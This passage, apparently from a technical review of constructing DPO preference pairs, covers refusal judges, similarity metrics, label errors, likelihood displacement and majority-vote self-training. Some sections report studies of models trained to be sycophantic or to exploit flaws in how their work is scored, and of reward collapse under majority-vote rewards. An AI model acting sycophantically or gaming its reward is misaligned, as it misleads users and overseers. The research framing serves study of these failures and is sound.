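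No published study appears to report how similar ordinary sentence embeddings are for a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request. The nearest evidence comes from tests of negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original sentence, and the ninth placed both equally close. One model gave a cosine similarity of 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation.

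Cao then used a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Where the ratings were between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 51.57% of cases. For pairs rated above 0.8, this happened in about 23% of cases. An example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows the same problem in a long sentence. Adding two unimportant words gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

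Refusals may be easier to separate than negations, because a refusal and a compliant answer usually differ in many words, while a negation may change only one. Trained classifiers can recognise refusals. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), a simple model based on words and phrases classified responses correctly 90.6% of the time, and the language model BERT reached 96.5%. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) trains a classifier on embeddings to sort refusals by type. Such a classifier can learn which directions in the embedding space matter for refusal, which cosine similarity cannot do.

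Training can also make embeddings sensitive to negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) fine-tuned an embedding model and the text metric BLEURT to do this. *NegBLEURT Forest* (2025) detects jailbreaks by comparing responses with the expected safe behaviour, using a negation-aware score. A developer could try a similar score as a consistency metric, but detecting jailbreaks is a different task from building preference pairs.

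### Judging the decision

The behavioural criterion here is whether the model helps or refuses, much as the criterion for programs is their output. Running a program shows its output directly, but a person or an automated system has to interpret a response to decide whether it is a refusal.

Searching for stock phrases is the simplest way to detect refusals, but it misses some and wrongly flags some helpful answers. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared this method with human labels on 50 responses. It correctly identified every compliant answer but only 36% of refusals, while a safety model correctly identified 88% of compliant answers and 84% of refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives an example of a helpful medical answer that a phrase filter counts as a refusal because it begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort". Safety models also make mistakes. *Understanding Refusal in Language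 Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that one often flagged nonsense as unsafe, which would make a broken response look like a successful jailbreak.

Many responses fall between a plain refusal and full compliance, so a judge needs rules for them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a warning followed by the harmful content as compliance, and an on-topic response without usable details as a refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) separates direct refusals from indirect ones, which offer an alternative without answering, but counts both as refusals.

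These rules matter for consistency training because Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes plays along with a role-play scenario without giving harmful information. Irpan and colleagues observed this more often after ACT than after BCT. If a judge mistook such a response for compliance, that response could be rejected in a pair with a plain refusal, and DPO would teach the model a style of refusing. Mistaking a harmful answer to the clean prompt for a refusal would be worse, because that answer could become the chosen response.

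Irpan and colleagues used a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge and checked its labels by hand. They agreed with 91% of its decisions on whether a response was unsafe and 79% of its decisions on whether it refused a harmless request, so the over-refusal figures are less reliable. Agreement is probably higher overall, because they picked difficult cases to check. The judge's labels did not measure the quality of the answers.

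### When the clean prompt gets a bad response

Consistency training copies the model's behaviour on the clean prompt, which may itself be bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. In models that were already sycophantic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0. Sycophancy fell in only 10% of ACT runs, compared with 35% of BCT runs.

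However, bad behaviour didn't always persist. In models trained to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, ACT cut this behaviour by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it takes much the same form across prompts, while the exploits vary. They explain why their sycophancy result differs from that of Irpan and colleagues by noting that the earlier study started with models whose responses to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic.

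Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. They therefore keep only clean prompts on which the model already behaves safely, which again depends on a reliable judge. Han and colleagues show another option when the plain request gets a poor response. To teach models to mention hazards, they gave the frozen copy a prompt that stated the relevant safety fact and trained the model to respond similarly without it. They note that the training signal weakens if no prompt gets the model to behave well.

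## How similar the chosen and rejected responses should be

After using a metric to decide which responses are better, a developer can usually still form many pairs from the candidate pool. In the pens example, any of the three correct responses can be paired with either of the two wrong ones, which gives six correctly labeled pairs. The two responses are more alike in some pairs than in others, and research seems to give opposite advice on how similar they should be. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends pairs whose responses have dissimilar embeddings. Huang and Goyal recommend pairs whose responses differ a lot in quality but little in anything else.

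### Similar pairs attract labeling errors

Zhang and colleagues wanted to choose which two responses to send to a human annotator. They cite estimates that 30% to 40% of the pairs in human-labeled preference data are wrong or ambiguous. To embed a response, they run it through the language model without its prompt and average the last-layer vectors of its tokens. They then compared four ways of choosing a pair:

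- **Hard:** the two responses with the highest cosine similarity.
- **Easy:** the two with the lowest.
- **Centroid:** the responses nearest the centres of two clusters.
- **Random:** any two responses.

The first experiment used Reddit posts, most with three comments each, and took the votes on the comments as labels. After DPO, the researchers measured how strongly each model favoured the chosen response in test pairs. For Llama-2 7B, the average margin was 3.65 with centroid pairs, 3.28 with easy pairs, 3.18 with random pairs and 2.85 with hard pairs. The order was the same for the two smaller models. Hard pairs were clearly the worst, but easy pairs, which are the most dissimilar, beat random ones only slightly. When GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's, the models trained on easy pairs lost the most comparisons.

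The second experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which has only one pair per prompt. The researchers sorted the pairs by similarity and trained on the more similar half, the less similar half or a random half. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

| Model and test | Random half | Similar half | Dissimilar half |
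|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, harmlessness | 54 | 53 | 55 |
| Pythia 2.8B, harmlessness | 64 | 65 | 69 |
| Llama-2 7B, harmlessness | 67 | 66 | 72 |
| Phi-1.5, helpfulness | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Pythia 2.8B, helpfulness | 71 | 66 | 72 |
| Llama-2 7B, helpfulness | 76 | 78 | 80 |

The dissimilar half did best in all six rows, but its lead over the random half was only 1 to 5 points. Each figure is based on 100 prompts. The paper gives a margin of error of 0.74 points, but its standard errors of 4.2 to 4.5 points imply a margin of about 7. So no single row is convincing, and the consistent direction across rows is better evidence than the size of any lead.

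To find out why similar pairs did worse, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel 200 pairs from each group. GPT-4's labels matched the original labels most often on dissimilar pairs and least often on similar ones. This supports their explanation that similar pairs contain more labeling errors. However, they did not retrain on corrected labels, so the errors may not account for the whole difference.

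### Unwanted differences in distant pairs

Distant pairs have a different problem, which Huang and Goyal demonstrated with Llama-2 7B. They always took the chosen response from Gemma 2 9B and the rejected one from Mistral 7B, a weaker model that used fewer emojis and less bold text. After training, five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in Llama-2's answers were emoji tokens, and its raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.43% to 8.99%. In a similar test on GSM8K, people wrote the chosen solutions and the model wrote the rejected ones. Accuracy dropped from 23.88% to 18.20%, and the model began to repeat nonsensical calculations.

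Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) scores a pair by how much of the difference between its responses is useful:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

- r is a reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one.
- e is the edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other.
- p is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model assigns to the two responses.
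- σ is the logistic function, as in the DPO loss.

When the reward margin r is small, σ(r) − 0.5 is close to r/4, so DCRM is roughly a quarter of the margin divided by the distance. It is negative when the reward model prefers the rejected response.

Returning to the pens responses, again with invented numbers, suppose the correct prose response r1 beats the wrong prose response r2 by a reward margin of 0.03, with e = 6 and p = 3. The score is 0.0075/10, or 0.00075. If the correct program r5 beats r2 by 0.05, with e = 50 and p = 19, the score is 0.0125/70, or about 0.00018. Choosing by reward margin alone would pair r5 with r2, while choosing by DCRM pairs r1 with r2, which differ in little except the arithmetic.

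Huang and Goyal tested the score by choosing pairs from existing pools built on 60,000 prompts. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates for models trained on the pairs with the largest reward margin and for models trained on the pairs with the highest DCRM. Before training, Llama-2 7B scored 12.57% and Llama-3.2 1B scored 14.15%.

| Trained model | Source of responses | Largest reward margin (%) | Highest DCRM (%) |
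|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | itself | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| Llama-2 7B | Mistral | 15.49 | 17.42 |
| Llama-2 7B | Gemma and Mistral | 16.20 | 16.82 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | itself | 22.80 | 24.77 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Mistral | 19.43 | 21.73 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Gemma and Mistral | 21.72 | 24.53 |

DCRM did better in every row, though the difference in the first row is negligible. The researchers suspect that Llama-2's own responses are so similar that there was little distance left to remove.

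Across the datasets tested, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the probability difference. On MT-Bench, the correlation with DCRM was only 0.20.

### Separating label errors from distance

Another of Huang and Goyal's experiments helps reconcile the two recommendations, because closeness was useful only when something else established that one response was better. When they removed the reward margin from DCRM and chose the closest pair, Llama-2's AlpacaEval score fell from 22.41% to 14.81%, not far above its score before training.

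Zhang and colleagues chose their pairs before anyone had labeled them, so they had no such evidence. Suppose annotators choose the wrong response in 30% of similar pairs and 10% of dissimilar ones. In 100 pairs of each kind, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 40 for the similar pairs and 80 for the dissimilar pairs, so the dissimilar pairs provide twice as much net guidance. If a program can check the answers and all the labels are correct, that advantage disappears, but the dissimilar pairs still contain the unwanted differences.

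The two recommendations are therefore compatible, since dissimilar pairs suit uncertain labels and similar pairs suit reliable ones. This is an inference, because neither study varied label accuracy and distance separately. The studies also used different distance measures, and two responses can have close embeddings but share few tokens.

For pairs made by agreement, ScPO's vote margin could replace the reward margin in DCRM. The developer would then look for the most similar pair among those with a clear difference in votes. Semantic voting is more prone to the labeling errors that Zhang and colleagues describe, because it takes both responses from one cluster without separate evidence of their quality.

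Probability-consistent preference optimization (PCPO, 2025) selects response pairs for mathematical reasoning in two steps. It first filters responses by whether the final answer is correct, then selects pairs by the consistency of token-level probabilities between the responses. The first step determines the labels, so similarity is needed only to choose among correctly labeled pairs.

### When both responses lose probability

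Even with correct labels, training on a pair of similar responses can cause likelihood displacement, in which both responses lose probability and other responses gain it. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. For OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

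This happens because a model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of an internal vector for the text so far and that token's output vector. Training on this pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the one for "Never". The subtraction cancels most of what the two words have in common.

Suppose, for illustration, that the output vectors are (1, 0.2) for "No", (1.2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". The first number represents negation and the second represents everything else. "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, 0.2), and one step in that direction changes the scores as follows:

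- "No" changes by −0.2 + 0.04 = −0.16.
- "Never" changes by −0.24.
- "Yes" changes by +0.2.

"No" has increased relative to "Never", as DPO requires, but "Yes" has increased the most. Training also changes the output vectors, which this example leaves out.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

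S⁺ is the sum of the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is the dot product of S⁺ and S⁻ minus the dot product of S⁺ with itself. A higher score means greater similarity and a greater risk of displacement. If S⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected response with S⁻ = (3, 0) scores 9 − 10 = −1, while one with S⁻ = (0, 3) scores 3 − 10 = −7. Longer rejected responses tend to have larger sums and therefore higher scores, so the researchers adjusted for length when they used the score to filter data.

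To test CHES, researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of its range. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the two responses' final internal vectors predicted this displacement. A short edit distance, which DCRM rewards, is therefore not a reliable warning sign of displacement, and a long one does not rule it out.

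In the most serious case, training intended to make models refuse unsafe requests more often made them refuse less often. For each request, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model and ranked refusals above non-refusals. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on unseen requests fell by similar amounts.

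Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the decline and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more than that lowered refusal rates again. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, as ScPO does, also prevented the decline but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs. Refusal rates fell whether the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals. A developer with only refusal labels could therefore remove many risky pairs by dropping those in which both responses refuse or neither does.

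### A margin that depends on distance

Filtering can discard most of the data. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) keep every pair and change the loss instead. They first prove that, under assumptions they consider realistic for neural networks, a model can bring the usual loss close to its lowest achievable value and still rank responses wrongly. This happens when the model can only give two responses slightly different scores, because the loss is then almost the same whichever response it ranks higher.

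Requiring the chosen response to lead by a fixed margin restores a guarantee about the ranking, but it demands the same separation from near-synonyms as from responses with very different meanings. The structure-aware version of DPO makes the margin proportional to distance:

L = −log σ(m − τ Δ(y⁺, y⁻))

Here m is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, τ is a positive constant, and Δ is a distance such as 1 minus the cosine of the responses' embeddings. If τ = 5, a pair with a distance of 0.02 has a margin of 0.1, and one with a distance of 0.5 has a margin of 2.5. When m is 1, the first pair has a gradient weight of 0.29 and the second 0.82, leaving aside the constant β. Ordinary DPO would give both a weight of 0.27.

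The new loss therefore pushes near-synonyms apart less than a large fixed margin does, but no less than ordinary DPO. Mohri and Zhong trained on 100 pairs whose two responses meant the same thing. Ordinary DPO stopped at a loss of 0.1695, with m at about 1.70, while the structure-aware loss fell to 0.003, with m at about 6.32. They present this result as more stable training, but it is puzzling because a larger m means that the model separated the synonyms further, which the method was supposed to avoid.

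On two general preference datasets, the structure-aware loss outperformed both DPO and SimPO, which uses a fixed margin, and the model trained with it won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons. But like ordinary DPO, the structure-aware loss allows likelihood displacement, and it could also amplify some labeling errors. In the pens example, mean cosine wrongly ranked r2 above r5. Because those two responses are far apart in form, the loss would require a large margin for the inverted pair.

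### Which differences a pair contains

A single distance or reward margin doesn't show whether a pair contains every difference the model needs to learn. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) found that this matters when success has more than one requirement. Their paper, *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, is mainly about testing models that check other models' work, but it also includes a controlled comparison of rules for making DPO pairs.

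In that comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote engine designs to meet given specifications. A design succeeded if it was feasible to make and close to a target mass, which a simulator checked. To build the pairs, the researchers relied on a learned critic that gave each design a feasibility score, s_F, and a mass score, s_M. They sampled 16 designs for each of 1,000 specifications and matched the four highest-ranked designs with the four lowest-ranked, which gave 4,000 pairs. The pool and the training recipe stayed the same, and only the ranking rule changed:

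- **Hard gate:** put designs with a predicted feasibility below 50% at the bottom and rank the rest by mass.
- **Weighted sum:** rank by w·s_F + s_M, with w set to 1, 0.1 or 0.005.
- **Log-probability:** add the logarithm of the predicted probability of feasibility to s_M.
- **Mass only:** rank by s_M.

The next table describes the pairs and the trained models. The feasibility contrast is the percentage of chosen designs that were feasible minus the percentage of rejected designs that were feasible. The mass contrast is how much lower the mass error was for chosen designs than for rejected ones, on a logarithmic scale. For Answer@16, the trained model generated 16 designs for each new specification, and the same selector picked one of them. The score is the fraction of specifications for which the selected design succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

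| Ranking rule | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Answer@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | .48 | .63 | .758 |
| Sum, w = 1 | .64 | .11 | .596 |
| Sum, w = 0.1 | .48 | .52 | .770 |
| Sum, w = 0.005 | .13 | .82 | .571 |
| Log-probability | .62 | .18 | .675 |
| Mass only | .03 | .84 | .519 |

With the same number of pairs from the same pool, the hard gate reached 0.758 and the plain sum 0.596. A rule that was good at selecting a single design did not necessarily build good pairs. On a validation set, the sum with w = 0.005 picked a successful design 23.8% of the time, compared with 13.4% for w = 0.1 and 9.0% for w = 1. Yet the model trained on pairs from w = 0.005 was one of the weakest, and the model trained on pairs from w = 0.1 was the strongest.

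The differences between the chosen and rejected designs suggest why. With w = 0.005, the rejected designs had much worse mass errors but were feasible nearly as often as the chosen ones, so the pairs gave little information about feasibility. With w = 1, the pairs gave little information about mass.

Cieślak and Łubiński summarise this with a bottleneck contrast, which compares each rule's contrasts with those of the hard gate and keeps the smaller ratio:

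b = min(feasibility contrast / .48, mass contrast / .63)

This gives 0.83 for w = 0.1 and 0.17 for w = 1. Across the five rules other than the gate, b had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Answer@16. Five rules are too few to establish a general law, but a later test with a 7-billion-parameter model is consistent with this correlation. In that test, a sum with w = 0.05, chosen for balanced contrasts, scored 0.565, and the hard gate scored 0.562.

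In a stricter test, the researchers preregistered a version of the rule that balances the contrasts without reference to a hard gate, and applied it to programs that process heart recordings. It did not match the gate in any of three model families, and scored 0.192 lower with Phi models. The researchers therefore recommend that developers who can build pairs with a hard gate use those pairs directly.

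*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen response matters most, while the quality of the rejected one has a smaller effect. The engine results support this only in part, because the comparison depends on how one measures quality. With w = 0.005, 10.1% of the chosen designs met both requirements, compared with 8.9% for the hard gate, yet the trained model did much worse. However, only 35% of the chosen designs were feasible with w = 0.005, compared with 57% for the hard gate.

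Another result from the same experiment fits the 2025 finding better. The sum with w = 0.1 and the hard gate shared 65% of their chosen designs but only 15% of their complete pairs, and the models trained on them performed about equally well. The exact choice of rejected design seems to have mattered little as long as the two designs in each pair differed clearly in both feasibility and mass.

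## When the responses agree on a wrong answer

The majority answer can be wrong, and the vote count doesn't show when it is. Suppose seven of ten responses to one problem end in 12, which is correct, and seven of ten responses to another end in 15, which is wrong. The counts are identical, so a rule that only measures agreement treats the two problems alike. A better parser or embedding model won't help, because the pool of responses doesn't contain the information about which majority is correct.

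### The vote margin

The two problems differ in their vote margin, which Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, define as

Δ = p(right answer) − p(likeliest wrong answer),

where p is the probability that a single response gives that answer. Unlike ScPO's vote margin, which comes from counts within the pool, Δ depends on which answer is right. It is negative whenever the model's most likely answer is wrong.

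For a problem with only two possible answers, the effect of voting is easy to calculate:

| Chance that one response is right (%) | Vote margin | Chance that a vote of 9 is right (%) | Chance that a vote of 25 is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | +0.3 | 83 | 94 |
| 55 | +0.1 | 62 | 69 |
| 45 | −0.1 | 38 | 31 |
| 35 | −0.3 | 17 | 6 |

More samples help in the first two rows and hurt in the last two. Li and Long prove that the chance of a wrong answer shrinks exponentially with more samples when the margin is positive, and that the chance of a right answer does so when the margin is negative. If the likeliest wrong answer has probability q and the right one has a lower probability p, a vote over b responses returns the right answer with probability at most (1 − (√q − √p)²)^b. In the last row this limit is about 0.954^b, which is below 1% for 100 responses.

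The most common answer is often wrong. When Li and Long had GPT-4.1 mini answer each MATH500 problem nine times, a wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 27.2%. They cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which may have added some errors. For both models, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems. Apart from ties, only these problems could produce an inverted pair, in which the correct response is rejected. On another 21% to 22% of problems, no response was right, so any pair would contain two wrong answers.

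Agreement alone puts no limit on how often the majority is wrong, so a developer needs some labeled problems to estimate the error rate. Li and Long used 659 GSM8K problems with known answers to choose among four pool sizes for GPT-4.1 mini. With the best pool size, 3.9% of the answers were wrong, and their method guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 10.9%. With 250 problems from MATH500, the observed rate was 28.0% and the limit was 47.0%, so the limits are loose on both datasets.

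### Voting on hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted the questions on which voting lowers accuracy. The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. A vote over 64 responses was less likely to be right than a single response on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

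Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses. If a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and a wrong answer most often, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of the other three options 20% of the time, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. Llama's result is weaker evidence because guessing among four options would give 25%.

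For preference data, it matters more how often the most common answer is right at each level of agreement:

| Vote share of the most common answer | Qwen, questions | Qwen, right (%) | Llama, questions | Llama, right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9 | 79 | 30.4 |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7 | 84 | 33.3 |
| 75% or more | 59 | 52.5 | 35 | 28.6 |

An agreement threshold of 75% would keep 59 of Qwen's questions, and the chosen response would be wrong on almost half of them. For Llama, high agreement brought no visible advantage, though 35 questions are too few to show that it made things worse.

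Bahuguna also used agreement to decide how many responses to sample. The procedure drew eight responses and returned the most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it voted over 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting over 64. The design partly explains this, because both branches end in a vote and the procedure had no way to avoid a wrong majority. The table is better evidence that agreement was a poor guide. Bahuguna withdrew an earlier explanation that covered both agreement and entropy, and leaves the reason open.

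Entropy failed for the clearer reason that it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Entropy here means the model's uncertainty about each next token, not semantic entropy. Bahuguna averaged it over whole responses of about 602 tokens, only one of which is the answer. In a sample of responses, the average was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, while the entropy at the answer token alone was 0.0536.

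Measuring confidence at the answer token didn't solve the problem. Even in responses that disagreed with the majority, the model typically favored its answer over the next option by more than 700 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already settled the answer by that point. Across questions, very high confidence was slightly more common in correct responses than in wrong ones. But preference pairs compare responses to the same question, and among those there was no detectable difference.

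### Sending doubtful pairs to an oracle

*CoAct* brings in outside information by sending some pairs to an oracle, a source of trusted labels. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and final-answer equality determines the chosen and rejected responses.
2. An agreement threshold divides the pairs into a high-agreement and a low-agreement group.
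3. The oracle checks 300 pairs and swaps the two responses where the label is wrong. Some of the 300 are the pairs with the lowest vote shares, and the rest are suspicious pairs from the high-agreement group.
4. The model trains on the checked pairs and on the unchecked high-agreement pairs. It also writes new problems modelled on ones the oracle has confirmed, and trains on those that pass the threshold.

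The method looks for suspicious pairs in the high-agreement group by comparing problems instead of responses. It measures how far the model's internal vector for each problem lies from the vectors of problems whose pairs the oracle confirmed in the previous round, then sends the most distant problems to the oracle. In the last round with Llama-3 8B, 82.6% of the pairs selected this way were wrong on GSM8K, 87.3% on MATH and 84.2% on WebInstruct, which the study used for physics reasoning. Among pairs selected from the same group for having the lowest vote shares, 70.4%, 74.2% and 72.6% were wrong.

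The vote on final answers still defines agreement and determines which response is better, while embedding distance only helps decide which votes to check. This distance also uses the oracle's earlier labels, which comparing responses within a single pool cannot provide. Even the lower set of error rates is concerning, because all of those pairs had passed the agreement threshold.

The best threshold was four or five votes out of eight, close to ScPO's best setting of four. Vote share correlated with accuracy at 0.78 to 0.98, depending on the dataset and the round, and the correlation rose as training continued. Correlations this high are hard to get from individual right-or-wrong answers, so they were probably calculated from averages over groups of problems. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that answers with high agreement are usually right. If accuracy were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%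 at four evenly spaced vote shares, the correlation would be 1, but most answers in the top group would be wrong.

The next table separates the contributions of the data sources. It shows the percentage of test problems that Llama-3 8B solved after four rounds.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.53 | 4.62 | 7.69 |
| Oracle-checked pairs | 36.38 | 11.95 | 13.53 |
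| Oracle-checked pairs and pairs labeled by vote | 41.23 | 12.12 | 15.21 |
| Oracle-checked pairs and new problems | 39.85 | 13.34 | 13.89 |
| All three | 43.58 | 14.46 | 15.97 |

Training on pairs labeled by vote added almost five points on GSM8K but only 0.2 on MATH, where the starting model solved fewer than 5% of the problems. *CoAct* also started slowly on MATH. It reached 8.46% after one round, while four other ways of choosing pairs for the oracle reached 11.0% to 11.4%, and it took the lead only in the third round. The paper says this was probably because the model's early responses were too noisy to label reliably. The oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, though GPT-5 without them gave comparable results.

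A theorem in the paper estimates when mixing the two kinds of labels should help. Let N_o be the number of oracle-labeled pairs, N_v the number labeled by vote and ε the error rate of the votes. Training on the oracle's pairs alone then leaves the model further from the best possible one, by a factor of at least

√(1 + N_v(1 − 2ε)² / N_o).

With 300 oracle pairs and 1,200 vote pairs, the factor is 1.56 if 20% of the votes are wrong and 1.08 if 40% are. The theorem assumes random errors, but a model's repeated mistakes may follow a pattern.

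### Repeated training on majority answers

The average vote share rose from round to round in *CoAct*, as agreement did in ScPO. The model may be improving, but training on majority answers can also raise agreement without improving accuracy. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward for matching the majority eventually drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

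In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, sampling 32 responses to each problem and rewarding those that gave the majority answer, which they recomputed at every step. At first, accuracy on unseen competition problems rose about as fast as it did with correct labels. When they trained on DAPO, a difficult set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps the model answered every problem with 1, along with incoherent text. Giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward because all the responses agree. Training on the easier MATH problems also led to collapse, but only after more than two passes through the data.

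Later work found similar failures. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly but then gave 0 as its final answer, because training had rewarded agreement. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), prolonged training with majority-vote rewards failed for every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised for maths. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards based on a model's own outputs. With every reward, performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the training settings.

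Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a labeled 1% of DAPO, which worked because accuracy on the other test sets peaked at about the same step. They also used fixed majority answers from the original model, which made training stable and gave comparable accuracy. Finally, they trained on only the third of DAPO with the highest vote shares. This selection prevented collapse for three passes through the data and gave results comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct labels. It may only postpone the collapse, because the reward soon settled near its maximum and left the model little to learn from.

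*Co-rewarding* also kept training stable by using reworded versions of each question. He et al. found that training on very small datasets avoids collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers are all wrong.

The collapses occurred in reinforcement learning with constantly updated votes. Preference training usually computes the votes once per round from a fixed model, much as the second remedy does, so collapse is probably less likely. But ScPO, PFPO and *CoAct* ran for only two to four rounds, so their results can't show what would happen after twenty.

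### When wrong votes cancel out

PFPO improved its model even though more than a third of the self-made tests had wrong expected outputs. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the updates from many prompts. If the updates from wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while updates from correct labels reinforce one another. But updates from wrong labels also reinforce one another when they push in the same direction.

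To test this, they measured the cosine between the update from each set of labels and the update from correct labels on the same maths responses. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Labels | Wrong labels (%) | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| Correct labels with random errors | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| Correct labels with errors based on length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
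| Correct labels with more errors based on length | 31.4 | −0.129 |

These are estimates, so a value can slightly exceed 1. The length-based errors marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct. At the same error rate, random errors left the direction unchanged, while length-based errors nearly destroyed it. The majority vote's errors behaved like random ones.

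Training on majority answers sometimes corrected a wrong majority. Among 66 hard test problems on which Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps. Training on correct answers still produced a better model. On MATH500, a vote over 64 responses solved 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on majority answers and 84.5% after training on correct answers. The difference was smaller for single responses, whose accuracy rose 23.7 points with majority answers and 26.2 points with correct answers.

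By this measure, the fixed labels that prevented collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment are worse than fresh labels. At step 20, majority answers from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but supplied only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for fresh labels. These measurements all come from short reinforcement learning runs, so they may not carry over to DPO.

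### Majority answers for training vision-language judges

In one experiment, choosing the better response by majority vote worked better than choosing it with an answer key. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained a judge model to compare two responses to a question about an image. For questions with short answers, they sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.2-11B. If at least five gave the most common answer, they labeled that answer as better and paired it with a random different one. The judge compared each pair in both orders and explained its verdicts. They fine-tuned the judge only on explanations from pairs where it chose the majority answer both times. For comparison, they also built pairs using an answer key.

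Majority pairs produced better judges, by an average of 8.6% on the reasoning part of one benchmark and 9.5% on the visual question answering part of another. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of training data, since more of the majority pairs survived the filter. Cutting the majority set to the size of the other set reduced the judge's performance, but some difference remained. They suggest a second explanation, that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In one example, the judge relied on style and overlooked a transcription error.

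The second explanation shows why an answer key may not be enough, but not why a vote would be better, since voting doesn't check the reasoning either. The extra data may also contain errors. The judge started as the same model that wrote the responses, so it may have accepted that model's majority answers more readily, even when they were wrong. The method also fine-tunes on filtered explanations instead of training directly on pairs, so DPO might not benefit in the same way.

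### Whether a looser metric makes shared errors worse

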